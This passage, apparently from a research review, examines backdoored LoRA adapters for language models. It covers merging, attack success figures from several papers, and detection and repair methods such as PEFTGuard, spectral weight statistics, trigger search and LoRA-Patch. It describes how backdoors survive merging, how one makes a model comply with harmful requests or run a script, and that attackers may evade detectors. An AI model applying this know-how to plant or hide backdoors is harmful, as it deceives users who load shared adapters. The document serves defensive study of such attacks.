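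The small size matters because the attack needs someone to download the adapter. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, argues that people have little reason to download a whole model from a stranger when established developers offer tested ones. Trying an adapter is less of a commitment, because users keep a base model they already trust and can drop the adapter if it doesn't help with a task such as role-play or medical questions. Several programs for running models also let users swap adapters while the model is running. This account of user behavior is plausible, but *LoRATK* doesn't test whether users would download a poisoned adapter.

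People share adapters in large numbers. On 8 May 2025, *LoRATK* counted 4,543 adapters for four popular models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, and 4,311 of them (95%) were LoRA adapters. A search of the site for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results. A year later, Lelle put the number of LoRA adapters on public hubs at "hundreds of thousands". These last two figures may both be right, because a keyword search can miss adapters that don't use the word and people kept uploading new ones in the meantime. These figures don't measure how many adapters are malicious, and the 95% compares LoRA only with other kinds of adapter, not with fully fine-tuned models.

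A backdoor in an adapter also works without any text in the prompt, as long as the user keeps the adapter loaded. Full fine-tuning has the same advantage over attacks through the prompt.

### What merging does to a backdoor

Users can combine adapters made for the same base model, for example one for mathematics and one for programming. If the adapters' updates to a frozen matrix W are ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the merged layer computes

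$$h = Wx + \lambda_1\,\Delta W_1 x + \lambda_2\,\Delta W_2 x$$

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each adapter contributes. Suppose the first adapter is useful and the second contains a backdoor. On text without the trigger, the second update adds little, so the first does its job. On text with the trigger, the second update pushes towards the attacker's answer. The merged model can therefore have both the skill and the backdoor.

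Whether the backdoor still works depends on how much weight the poisoned adapter gets. In the earlier simplified example, the model's score for "negative" was 4 higher than its score for "positive" on a complaint, and the trigger added 9 to the score for "positive". If the user adds the poisoned adapter at full strength, "positive" wins by 5. If the user averages it with one clean adapter, the trigger adds only 4.5, and "positive" wins by 0.5. With two clean adapters, the trigger adds 3, and "negative" wins by 1. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the clean adapters don't change the original gap of 4, and because real networks are not linear from one layer to the next.

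*LoRA-as-an-Attack* used Llama 2 7B with a mathematics adapter and a programming adapter. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when someone asked about OpenAI. Another made it answer questions about Joe Biden negatively. The researchers first trained each backdoor together with the adapter's normal task, adding 1 to 2 poisoned examples for every 100 ordinary ones. That would be 8 to 16 for the mathematics adapter, which had about 800 training examples. They then trained a separate adapter on poisoned data alone and merged it with a clean mathematics adapter. The table gives the share of answers that mention Amazon and GPT-3.5's positivity score, from 0 to 100, for the answers about Biden.

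| Adapter | Mentions Amazon (%) | Positivity about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mathematics | 0 | 76.2 |
| Mathematics and backdoor trained together | 92.5 | 31.8 |
| Clean mathematics merged with a backdoor adapter | 90 | 51.3 |
| Poisoned mathematics merged with clean programming | 80 | 45.4 |
| Poisoned programming merged with clean mathematics | 55 | 60.0 |

Merging weakened the backdoors by very different amounts but never removed them. The scores on mathematics questions hardly changed, so a user who checked only those would not notice the backdoor. The Amazon percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 questions, in which a single answer would account for the difference between 92.5% and 90%.

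Some of the loss may come from the way the researchers merged. They added the small matrices instead of the finished updates, and

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two products connect what one adapter detects to what the other adapter outputs. No one trained these connections, so they could interfere with the skill, the backdoor or both.

They also moved the poisoned adapters to Llama 2 Chat, a further-trained version of the same model. The mathematics adapter still made it mention Amazon 60% of the time, but the programming adapter did so only 15% of the time, down from 85%. A poisoned adapter can therefore work on a model closely related to the one it was trained for.

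Dong and colleagues designed two attacks for adapters. In the Polished attack, a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the attacker's content fit naturally into the text. The Fusion attack is for an attacker who doesn't have the data used to train a popular adapter. The attacker trains a second adapter on unrelated data, and on triggered examples the loss covers only the attacker's content. This "over-poisoned" adapter may produce that content even without the trigger. The attacker then adds its update to the popular adapter's, which is meant to restore normal behaviour on clean text and keep the backdoor.

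On a 13-billion-parameter model with 492 poisoned examples, ordinary poisoning put the attacker's keywords in about 50% of answers, and Fusion put them in nearly 100%. The results were much more mixed when the model operated software. In one test, the backdoor was supposed to make a 33-billion-parameter model download and run a script (the researchers used a harmless one). Fusion succeeded 86% of the time, a figure Dong and colleagues feature in their introduction, but this took as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With 30% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, Fusion succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary poisoning. In a similar test with email, Fusion didn't work.

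*LoRATK* compared more ways of combining a backdoor with a useful skill. These averages are for Llama 3.1 8B. The normal task was answering commonsense questions, and the three planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing to answer.

| Method | Backdoor success (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 87.5 |
| Skill and backdoor trained together | 99.7 | 87.4 |
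| Merged adapters that update the same matrices | 55.3 | 85.9 |
| Merged with a backdoor adapter that updates only the MLPs | 95.8 | 84.8 |
| Fusion | 89.5 | 80.9 |

Plain merging lost nearly half of the backdoor's effect, but an adapter that updated only the MLPs lost very little. This fits Lelle's finding that the MLPs matter more to the backdoor than attention does. It also means that an attacker could train one backdoor adapter and merge it with many popular ones, which *LoRATK* presents as the main danger. But merging can make an adapter noticeably worse at its intended task. On a programming test, the clean adapter scored 43.7 and the best merged one 34.9, so a user choosing an adapter for programming might well pick another.

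Other research treats merging as a way to weaken backdoors. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes averaging a suspect model with several others, on the hypothesis that this weakens any backdoor it contains. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies participants who train adapters separately and exchange them. The attacker in that study normally discards every adapter it receives, because merging in others' adapters is known to dilute a backdoor. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes the opposite outcome, in which a model merged from several downloaded ones inherits a backdoor from one of them.

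Both outcomes are possible because a backdoor is like any other ability a model learns. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion after merging a model trained on clean data with one trained on backdoor data. What survives depends on how strong each contribution is, as in the example with scores. An attacker who expects dilution can make the backdoor stronger beforehand. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tests defences against two attacks on merged classifiers, one using full fine-tuning and the other using LoRA. The LoRA attack is less effective by itself, so it multiplies the difference between the poisoned and clean models by four. In the example with three averaged adapters, that would raise the trigger's contribution from 3 to 12.

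It is unclear how well these results apply to language models that classify text, since *LoRA-as-an-Attack*, Dong and colleagues and *LoRATK* all measured longer answers. One result suggests that a backdoor with a fixed label might not survive plain merging well. In *LoRATK*, the backdoor worked only 0.6% of the time after plain merging when every poisoned example had the same insulting sentence as its answer, compared with 27.6% when the insults varied. *LoRATK* suggests this is because models are not usually trained on one constant answer. A classification backdoor always has one constant answer, the target label, but clean classification data also repeats a few label words, so the same problem may not arise.

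### How the three routes compare

The table leaves out model editing and activation steering.

| | Full-parameter fine-tuning | Adapter | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Part of the training data, or a victim who downloads the whole model | Part of the training data, or a victim who loads the adapter | The instructions or examples in the prompt |
| Computing cost | Several data-centre cards for a seven-billion-parameter model | One consumer card, even for some much larger models | No training, but extra text with every query |
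| Persistence | As long as the model is in use, though clean training may weaken it | Until the user unloads the adapter, or indefinitely if someone merges it into the base | Until someone deletes the text |
| Who can inspect the poisoned part | Anyone with the weights, which are hard to interpret | Anyone with the adapter file, which is smaller but also hard to interpret | Whoever can read the prompt, often the platform but not the user |

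Adapters do well on cost and ease of distribution. Pang and colleagues also mention impact, and the most direct evidence on that for classification comes from *ELBA-Bench*, which tested seven attacks that use PEFT and five without fine-tuning. The table shows the ASRs (%) of the PEFT attacks on Llama 2 7B, with the best attack without fine-tuning in the last row.

| Attack | SST-2 | SMS spam | AG News | DBPedia |
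|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 51.5 | 54.0 | 27.4 | 7.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | 57.8 | 100 | 31.6 | 98.5 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 55.3 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Cao and colleagues | 81.5 | 100 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 81.5 | 80.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Qiang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stated rule in the prompt | 100 | 100 | 97.6 | 50.4 |

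The best PEFT attacks in *ELBA-Bench* do better on classification than attacks without fine-tuning, especially on DBPedia, which has 14 labels. *ELBA-Bench* concludes that PEFT attacks do better consistently, but a rule in the prompt beats the PEFT attack BadNets on all four datasets. The BadNets scores are close to the share each label would have if all labels were equally common, so the BadNets backdoor may not have formed at all. The choice of trigger evidently matters as much as whether the attacker trains the model.

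Some of the high attack success rates (ASRs) are also misleading. On SMS spam with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, four of the PEFT attacks have an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy between 50% and 57.5%, so these models may be giving the target label to nearly every message.

None of these results compares adapters with full fine-tuning, because *ELBA-Bench* left full fine-tuning out. The paper argues that attackers can rarely access pretraining data. This is a fair reason to leave out attacks on pretraining, but an attacker doesn't need that data to download a pretrained model, fine-tune all its weights and publish the result, as Kurita and colleagues did with BERT.

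### Counting the attacks in the literature

The seven PEFT attacks in *ELBA-Bench* don't show that PEFT is the most common route either. The benchmark was designed to cover PEFT and attacks without fine-tuning, so it could not show whether full fine-tuning was more common. It also re-ran older attacks with PEFT regardless of the method their inventors had used, including BadNets, which is four years older than LoRA.

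The list of representative attacks in the 2024 survey by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to a count. Of its 16 entries, seven are labelled "fine-tuning", five are labelled as some form of prompt-tuning, LoRA or instruction tuning, and four are labelled as using no fine-tuning. By these labels, full fine-tuning is the most common. However, several entries are in the wrong group. PoisonedRAG belongs with the attacks without fine-tuning, and BadEdit fits none of the three groups. The entry for instruction tuning (Wan and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues) belongs mostly under full fine-tuning. So does the entry for P-tuning, a study of weight poisoning by Zhao, Gan and colleagues.

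With these entries moved, full fine-tuning still has seven entries, PEFT has three, attacks without fine-tuning have five, and BadEdit is in a category of its own. This count is inconclusive because the list is only a selection, the survey's text describes more PEFT attacks than the list includes, and the label "fine-tuning" doesn't guarantee that an experiment updated every weight. But the count doesn't support the claim that PEFT was already the most common route in 2024. The survey says only that PEFT attacks and attacks without fine-tuning are leading new trends.

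In a newer survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say the literature most often assumes an attacker who can add malicious examples to the training data but cannot directly change the model's parameters. They list the distribution of poisoned adapters as a separate type of attack. When the attacker only supplies data, the victim decides whether to train every weight or an adapter. Lelle calls LoRA the standard way to customise a language model. If that is right, many data-poisoning attacks would end up in adapters because developers prefer them. This is probably the best argument for what Pang and colleagues say, though they don't make it.

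Lelle also says that researchers have studied backdoors thoroughly in full-model training but hardly at all in LoRA adapters, which seems to contradict *Paladin* directly. *JailbreakLoRA* likewise describes the dangers of adapter-sharing platforms as underexplored. These statements can be reconciled using the review in *LoRATK*, which says that planting backdoors with LoRA was already common, but that earlier studies used it as a less resource-intensive substitute for full fine-tuning and often merged the adapter into the model. Those studies examined the resulting model, not the adapter as something people share. PEFT can therefore be a common training method in backdoor experiments even though few papers examine poisoned adapters as a separate threat.

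### Researchers and attackers

Researchers often have to repeat the training, which gives them a strong reason to use LoRA that many attackers don't share. *ELBA-Bench* includes more than 1,300 experiments. Lelle trained several adapters for some settings to see how much chance affected the result. Xu and colleagues switched to LoRA for their larger models because they lacked the computing power for anything else. An attacker may need only one working model and can rent the hardware for an afternoon. Even if most published attacks used adapters, that could reflect researchers' budgets more than what criminals usually do.

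There is very little evidence about real attacks. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on its recommendation, examined the projects reported on a vulnerability platform. They found no reported case of a poisoned adapter, but their check is about two years old and covered only cases that someone had noticed and reported. Later papers still describe such attacks as a possibility. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned adapters, says that adapters from third parties "may serve as carriers of hidden backdoors". In *LoRA-as-an-Attack*, *LoRATK* and Lelle's preprint, the researchers made the poisoned adapters themselves, and none of the three studies documents a confirmed attack on real users.

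The lack of reported cases doesn't show that public hubs are safe, because a user who never enters the trigger may see nothing to report. Adapters are a practical way to plant a backdoor and take little compute to train, but without reported cases there is no direct evidence that real attackers use them more than the alternatives.

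## Detecting and repairing poisoned adapters

A user who downloads an adapter has its weights and its base model, but not its training data, and doesn't know the trigger or the target label, if there is one. The base model is less of a worry, because its developer publishes it openly and users can check their copy against the original. Researchers have tried three defences for such a user: inspecting the adapter's weights, testing how the model behaves with the adapter loaded, and repairing a suspect adapter.

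### A classifier for adapter weights

A poisoned adapter has learned an association that a clean one has not, so its weights should differ in some way. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to find this difference from examples, in three steps.

PADBench is a collection of 13,300 adapters, each trained on its own subset of an ordinary dataset. Some of the subsets were poisoned before training, so it is known which adapters have a backdoor. The collection covers film reviews, news topics, question answering and general instructions. It includes several kinds of trigger and PEFT method, and base models as large as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

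Next, Sun and colleagues gave all the adapters the same shape. The matrices B and A change size with the rank, but their product BA does not, so the researchers computed BA for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacked the results. For Llama 2 7B, the stack has 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or just over a billion numbers.

Finally, they trained a neural network to label each stack clean or poisoned. A convolutional layer condenses the stack, and ordinary layers turn the result into a label. A defender can use the trained detector with only the adapter's weights, without running the language model.

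Sun and colleagues report that their detector, PEFTGuard, reached 99% accuracy for classification, using RoBERTa-base adapters trained on film reviews with a fixed sentence as the trigger. Their text gives 98.33% for the same test, which is probably the average of three runs, while 99% is the best. Four older detectors scored between 50% and 88%. On Llama 2 7B, PEFTGuard's accuracy was 98.33% to 100% for film reviews and news topics, with four kinds of trigger.

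All these tests used kinds of attack that the classifier had seen in training. The next table shows its results on AG News for kinds it had not seen. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

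| Trigger in the test | Trained on sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on syntax | Trained on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 98.3 / 0.996 | 50.0 / 0.670 | 61.3 / 0.845 | 50.0 / 0.718 |
| Rare word | 54.3 / 0.851 | 100 / 1.000 | 56.7 / 0.828 | 50.0 / 0.795 |
| Syntax | 54.3 / 0.892 | 50.0 / 0.722 | 99.3 / 0.998 | 50.0 / 0.849 |
| Style | 64.3 / 0.965 | 50.0 / 0.662 | 95.3 / 0.986 | 100 / 1.000 |

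In 11 of the 12 tests on a new kind of trigger, accuracy was between 50% and 64.3%. The AUC was often much higher, which means the classifier ranked the adapters fairly well but had its cut-off in the wrong place. A defender might be able to reset the cut-off using only clean adapters, which are easier to get than examples of an unknown attack.

Training on more attacks also helped. When Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of trigger and averaged the parameters of three classifiers, accuracy on a fourth kind was 90% to 95%. This is their best evidence about unknown attacks, but only the kind of trigger was new. The base model, news data, target label and poisoning rate (5%, or 50 poisoned examples per 1,000) stayed the same.

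The detector was trained on rank-256 adapters and scored at least 96% on ranks from 8 to 2,048. It also worked on three LoRA variants that were not in its training data, but it failed on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC there was 0.000, meaning it gave every poisoned adapter a lower suspicion score than every clean one.

A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier, trained on a new set of clean and poisoned adapters. The set can be fairly small. In one experiment, training on 100 adapters gave 97% accuracy, and training on 200 gave 100%.

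### Singular values and the size of the update

A method from February 2026 replaces the billion numbers with 20. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a simple rule from trigger to output to dominate an adapter's update. The update's singular values, σ₁ to σ_r in descending order, measure how strongly it acts along each of its r independent directions. If one direction dominates, σ₁ should be large compared with the others. Two of their five statistics measure this:

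$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad H=-\sum_j\pi_j\log\pi_j,\qquad \pi_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t\sigma_t}$$

In an invented example, a rank-4 update has singular values 3, 3, 2 and 2, which give a concentration E of 0.30 and an entropy H of 1.37. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, E rises to 0.70 and H falls to 0.94. The other three statistics are σ₁, the overall size of the update, and the update's kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

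The method calculates all five for the query, key, value and output matrices in layer 21, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. It puts them on a common scale and uses logistic regression to convert their weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the clean and poisoned scores don't overlap on a validation set, the method sets the cut-off a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned one.

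Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated a separate detector for each of three models with two to three billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

That result comes from a narrow test. The poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration set ("cf" and "Important update:") and the same range of poisoning rates, 1% to 5%. According to the abstract, the test adapters included code and classification tasks, but the clean ones were trained only on instruction, mathematics and question-answering data. The test therefore doesn't show whether the detector would wrongly flag a clean adapter trained for classification.

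The method can sometimes reveal the planted output as well as give a score. For Llama, the researchers translated the strongest direction of one update into words and looked for the planted output, a word such as "HACK", among the top 20. It ranked about fifth on average with 50 poisoned examples per 1,000, but was almost always absent with 10 per 1,000. A planted class label would be harder to notice, because an unpoisoned classifier's weights should also point towards its label words.

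Lelle found almost the opposite pattern in the poisoned prompt-injection filters. Measures of concentration were close to useless, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and measures of size worked best. In the February study, size was the weakest cue. Two differences between the experiments could explain this:

- Lelle's adapters updated seven matrices in all 28 layers, so the backdoor could spread out. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured one layer and appear to have trained only that layer, which would leave the backdoor just four matrices.
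- All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task, which makes small differences in size visible. The clean calibration adapters in the February study came from eight datasets, so their updates would differ in size anyway.

Lelle's best statistic starts with the size of each of the 196 updates, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix (d by k):

$$n=\frac{\|BA\|_F}{\sqrt{dk}}$$

Here ‖BA‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA. The statistic is the standard deviation of n over all 196 updates, and it takes less than a second to compute. The table gives the statistic's range in hundred-thousandths, with the number of adapters in brackets.

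| Base model and rank | Clean | Poisoned | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 16 | 10.24–10.52 (4) | 10.62–11.19 (30) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 8 | 7.75–8.13 (3) | 8.29–8.55 (3) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 32 | 12.55–12.81 (3) | 13.04–13.43 (3) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 | 5.78–6.32 (4) | 5.73–6.42 (19) | 0.645 |

At rank 16 on the small model, the separation is perfect but thin. The gap between the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned one is 0.10, about a third of the spread among the clean adapters. (Lelle describes it as roughly ten times that spread, which the printed values contradict.)

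On the 7B model, the statistic's ranges for clean and poisoned adapters overlap almost completely. Random differences between training runs changed the statistic more than the poison did. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. Adding more clean adapters would not help, because they could only widen the clean range.

The cut-off also depends on the rank. A defender who applied the rank-16 cut-off of 10.52 would miss every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flag every clean one of rank 32. The rank is usually in the adapter's configuration file, but the defender has to train clean adapters of that rank to find the right cut-off.

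On Llama 3.2 1B this statistic was again close to useless (0.556), while four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, a meaningless statistic would rank all three poisoned ones highest by chance 1 time in 20. Since Lelle tried 19 related statistics, a perfect score is weak evidence.

It is also unclear what the statistic detects. On the small Qwen model, adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples all exceeded the highest value among clean adapters, although their attack success rates (ASRs) were between 0% and 1.7%. A warning about a failed attack may still be useful, but the statistic may be responding to contradictory labels in the training data. If so, an unpoisoned adapter trained on carelessly labelled data could also exceed the cut-off.

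### Testing an adapter with possible triggers

A defender who can run the model can also search for phrases that change its answers. In Lelle's behavioural test, the defender takes prompts that are known injections, puts a phrase p in front of each and records r_p, the share that the adapter labels "benign". After m phrases, the defender computes two statistics:

$$\text{mean attack rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p,\qquad \text{outlier gap}=\max_p r_p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

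The gap between the best phrase's success rate and the mean is large when one phrase works far better than the rest, and the mean itself is large when many phrases work. For an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the best phrase succeeded 53% of the time and the mean was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. With 25 poisoned examples, several phrases worked, and the mean rose to 30%. For a clean adapter, the best phrase succeeded only 2% of the time. With 21 phrases and 60 injections, the test takes 1,260 classifications per adapter.

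Lelle tried three sets of phrases on 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for the small Qwen model. The trigger cited an RFC (an internet standards document). The last column shows the number of poisoned adapters that each statistic caught at the lowest cut-off that flagged no clean ones.

| Phrases | AUC, gap | AUC, mean | Caught by gap / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, including the exact trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 / 30 |
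| 20, with other RFCs but not the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 / 30 |
| 15, with no RFC | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 / 26 |

Removing the exact trigger made no difference to detection, because these adapters had learned to respond to almost any RFC. Removing all the RFCs caused some adapters to be missed, but only those with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable anyway. The stronger backdoors were still detected because a citation of the ISO 27001 standard also triggered them 35% to 38% of the time.

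Lelle knew the trigger when choosing the phrases, though. A real defender could include an RFC only by luck or good judgement. The table shows the results of a wrong guess, where no phrase resembled the second trigger, the longer phrase about an administrator's override. The last two columns are in percentage points and per cent, respectively.

| Adapter | ASR with the real trigger (%) | Outlier gap | Mean attack rate |
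|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Poisoned, first run | 81.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Poisoned, second run | 90.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Poisoned, third run | 66.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The outlier gap failed because the clean adapter had a larger gap than two of the three poisoned ones. The mean did somewhat better, flagging two of the three poisoned adapters at Lelle's cut-off of 0.8%. The third, which had the strongest backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, was exactly at the cut-off.

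Lelle set the cut-off for the gap at 2.5 points using four other clean adapters, and the clean adapter in this table also exceeds it. A single phrase that gets two of the 60 injections labelled "benign" is enough to exceed the cut-off. Lelle says that the cut-offs carry over to other models without adjustment, and they correctly classified seven 7B adapters and four Llama adapters. But one more clean adapter on the original model produced a false alarm.

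In the Llama results, phrases without an RFC worked as well as phrases with one, because the adapters had learned to respond to "per" and several of the phrases without an RFC happened to begin with that word.

A defender can use a program to search for a trigger instead of guessing it. Lelle tried a simplified version of Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method. It starts with 64 random six-token phrases and changes them piece by piece to push the adapter towards "benign". The search perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. Lelle calls this the easiest possible test, saying that the backdoors were at full strength. But each poisoned adapter was trained on 15 poisoned examples, which gave an average ASR of only 31% in the main experiments, so the test may have been harder than Lelle suggests.

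STRIP, another older method, rated the clean adapter as more suspicious than the poisoned one in every comparison. It assumes that a trigger keeps the answer steady when the defender adds unrelated text. Here the clean adapters gave steadier answers because they kept answering "injection", while in the poisoned adapters the trigger competed with the added text.

Weight inspection and behavioural tests can each detect poisoned adapters that the other misses. On the small Qwen model, the norm statistic caught all six adapters that either behavioural statistic had missed in tests without RFC phrases. On the 7B model, the norm statistic was too unreliable to add anything.

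### Why most flagged adapters could be clean

A detector's sensitivity is the share of poisoned adapters it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean adapters it clears. Suppose both are 99%, and a hub screens 100,000 adapters, of which 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. The poisoning rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 99 | 1 | 100 |
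| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged adapters are poisoned, or about 9%. In general, if a share p of all adapters is poisoned, the share of flagged adapters that are poisoned is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

In a test set that is half poisoned, about 99% of the adapters the same detector flagged would be poisoned. On the hub, only about 9% are, because clean adapters outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1 and the small share of clean adapters wrongly flagged makes up most of the flags.

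The screening would still be useful because it reduces 100,000 adapters to 1,098 and misses only one poisoned adapter. If the hub then ran a second, equally accurate test on those 1,098, about 98 poisoned and 10 clean adapters would remain, so 91% of the final flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both might well flag a clean adapter trained on unusual data.

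The published tests are too small to show that a detector has the specificity a hub would need. A detector that makes no mistakes on 50 clean adapters, as in the February study, could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, fewer than 2% of the flags on this hub would be correct. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

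Those adapters would also have to resemble the ones on real hubs. Lelle's clean adapters differed mainly in their random seeds. People who share adapters use different ranks, learning rates, tasks and data, and any of these can change the weights more than a backdoor does. A test set made in one laboratory probably understates how often detectors would flag clean adapters in use.

Sensitivity to unknown attacks is just as uncertain, because all these studies used adapters that the researchers had poisoned themselves. The two most informative tests used unfamiliar triggers, and performance fell in both. PEFTGuard's accuracy dropped to between 90% and 95% on a new kind of trigger, even after training on three others, and Lelle's outlier gap failed on a trigger that no test phrase resembled. At 93% sensitivity and specificity, only 1.3% of the adapters flagged on the hub would be poisoned. An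 attacker who knows how a detector works may also be able to evade it.

These experiments support the more modest claim that ordinary poisoning leaves measurable traces and that a detector can find attacks similar to those in its calibration set. A clean result is therefore better evidence against such attacks than against unfamiliar ones.

### Repairing a suspect adapter

A user who trusts the base model can always remove a backdoor by unloading the adapter, but then loses the skill too. Repair aims to keep the skill. (RoRA, described earlier, deals with the opposite case, in which the base model is poisoned.)

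*LoRA-Patch* describes a repair that leaves both the base model and the adapter unchanged. It adds vectors to the model's activations while it runs, as in the steering attack TA2, but for defence. The user needs a small set of harmful requests and a small set of harmless ones, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run both sets through the base model and, in each layer, subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is the layer's refusal direction.
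2. Do the same with the adapter loaded.
3. Scale the base model's direction to length 1 and call it b. Take the part of the adapted model's direction that is at right angles to b, scale it to length 1 and call it o.
4. In each of the last eight layers, replace the activations h with

$$h'=h+1.1\,b+0.6\,o$$

The patch therefore pushes mostly towards the trusted model's way of refusing. The idea came from a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, in which five backdoored adapters shifted the refusal direction much further than one clean adapter did. Preparing the patch for Llama 3 8B took about 15 seconds.

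The tests used rank-32 adapters that solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The poisoning rate was 5%, or roughly 370 examples if the researchers used the whole training set. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The five attacks were BadNets, Virtual Prompt Injection, Sleeper (a trigger based on context), the Composite Backdoor Attack and an attack with several separate triggers. The table gives percentages before and after the patch.

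| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.7 → 22.2 | 68.7 → 34.3 | 82.8 → 51.5 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 77.8 → 55.5 | 77.8 → 54.6 | 75.8 → 53.5 |
| Sleeper | 82.8 → 44.4 | 78.8 → 50.5 | 80.8 → 55.6 |
| Composite | 82.8 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 31.3 | 81.8 → 57.6 |
| Several triggers | 68.7 → 26.2 | 68.7 → 30.3 | 69.7 → 32.3 |
| Average ASR | 76.8 → 39.0 | 73.7 → 40.2 | 78.2 → 50.1 |
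| Average mathematics accuracy | 72.3 → 70.3 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 59.7 → 57.4 |

The three rival defences were further training on clean data, pruning (removing some weights) and CROW, which trains on clean data with an extra penalty. None of them changed the average ASR on any model by more than 3.5 percentage points, and some raised it. Their average accuracy was between 56.7% and 71.9%, mostly slightly below that of the unrepaired adapters.

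LoRA-Patch is clearly better than these three, but it still lets two-fifths to half of the triggered attacks succeed. It did worse with adapters for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The average ASR on these adapters fell from 73.5% to 42.0% on Llama 3, from 75.4% to 60.4% on Llama 3.1 and only from 78.6% to 71.1% on Mistral. Accuracy hardly changed.

The results depend heavily on which layers are steered. On Llama 3 with BadNets, steering the middle layers reduced both the ASR and mathematics accuracy to zero. Steering the early layers also gave an accuracy of zero, but the ASR was 100%, presumably because broken output contains no refusal and so counts as compliance. Steering the last eight layers more strongly lowered the ASR to 10.1% but reduced accuracy by six points. As with RoRA, a user who doesn't know the trigger can't use the ASR to choose the setting.

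LoRA-Patch probably would not help a poisoned classifier. Its vectors push the model towards refusing, which helps when the backdoor suppresses refusals. A backdoor that makes a classifier label complaints "positive" does not involve refusals, so there is no reason to expect the same push to restore the correct label.

Sun and colleagues tested repairs on a Llama 2 7B adapter that classifies film reviews and has a fixed sentence as its trigger. They assumed the user has 5,000 clean labelled reviews.

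| Repair | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.88 |
| Further training on clean reviews | 9.8 | 93.92 |
| DPO | 0 | 64.56 |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2 | 96.12 |

Fine-mixing combines the poisoned weights with the clean pretrained ones, which weakens everything the adapter learned, including the backdoor. It then trains the model on clean reviews to restore its ability to classify them. This method did best here, leaving the attack success rate only about 2.6 percentage points above the 4.6% measured without any attack. DPO removed the backdoor but left a classifier not much better than guessing.

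This is one attack on one adapter, and 5,000 labelled reviews is a large requirement for someone who downloaded an adapter to avoid training one. With that many reviews and a trusted base model, the user could train a new adapter instead of repairing the suspect one. Repair makes most sense when the downloaded adapter has a skill that the user can't reproduce by training on their own data.
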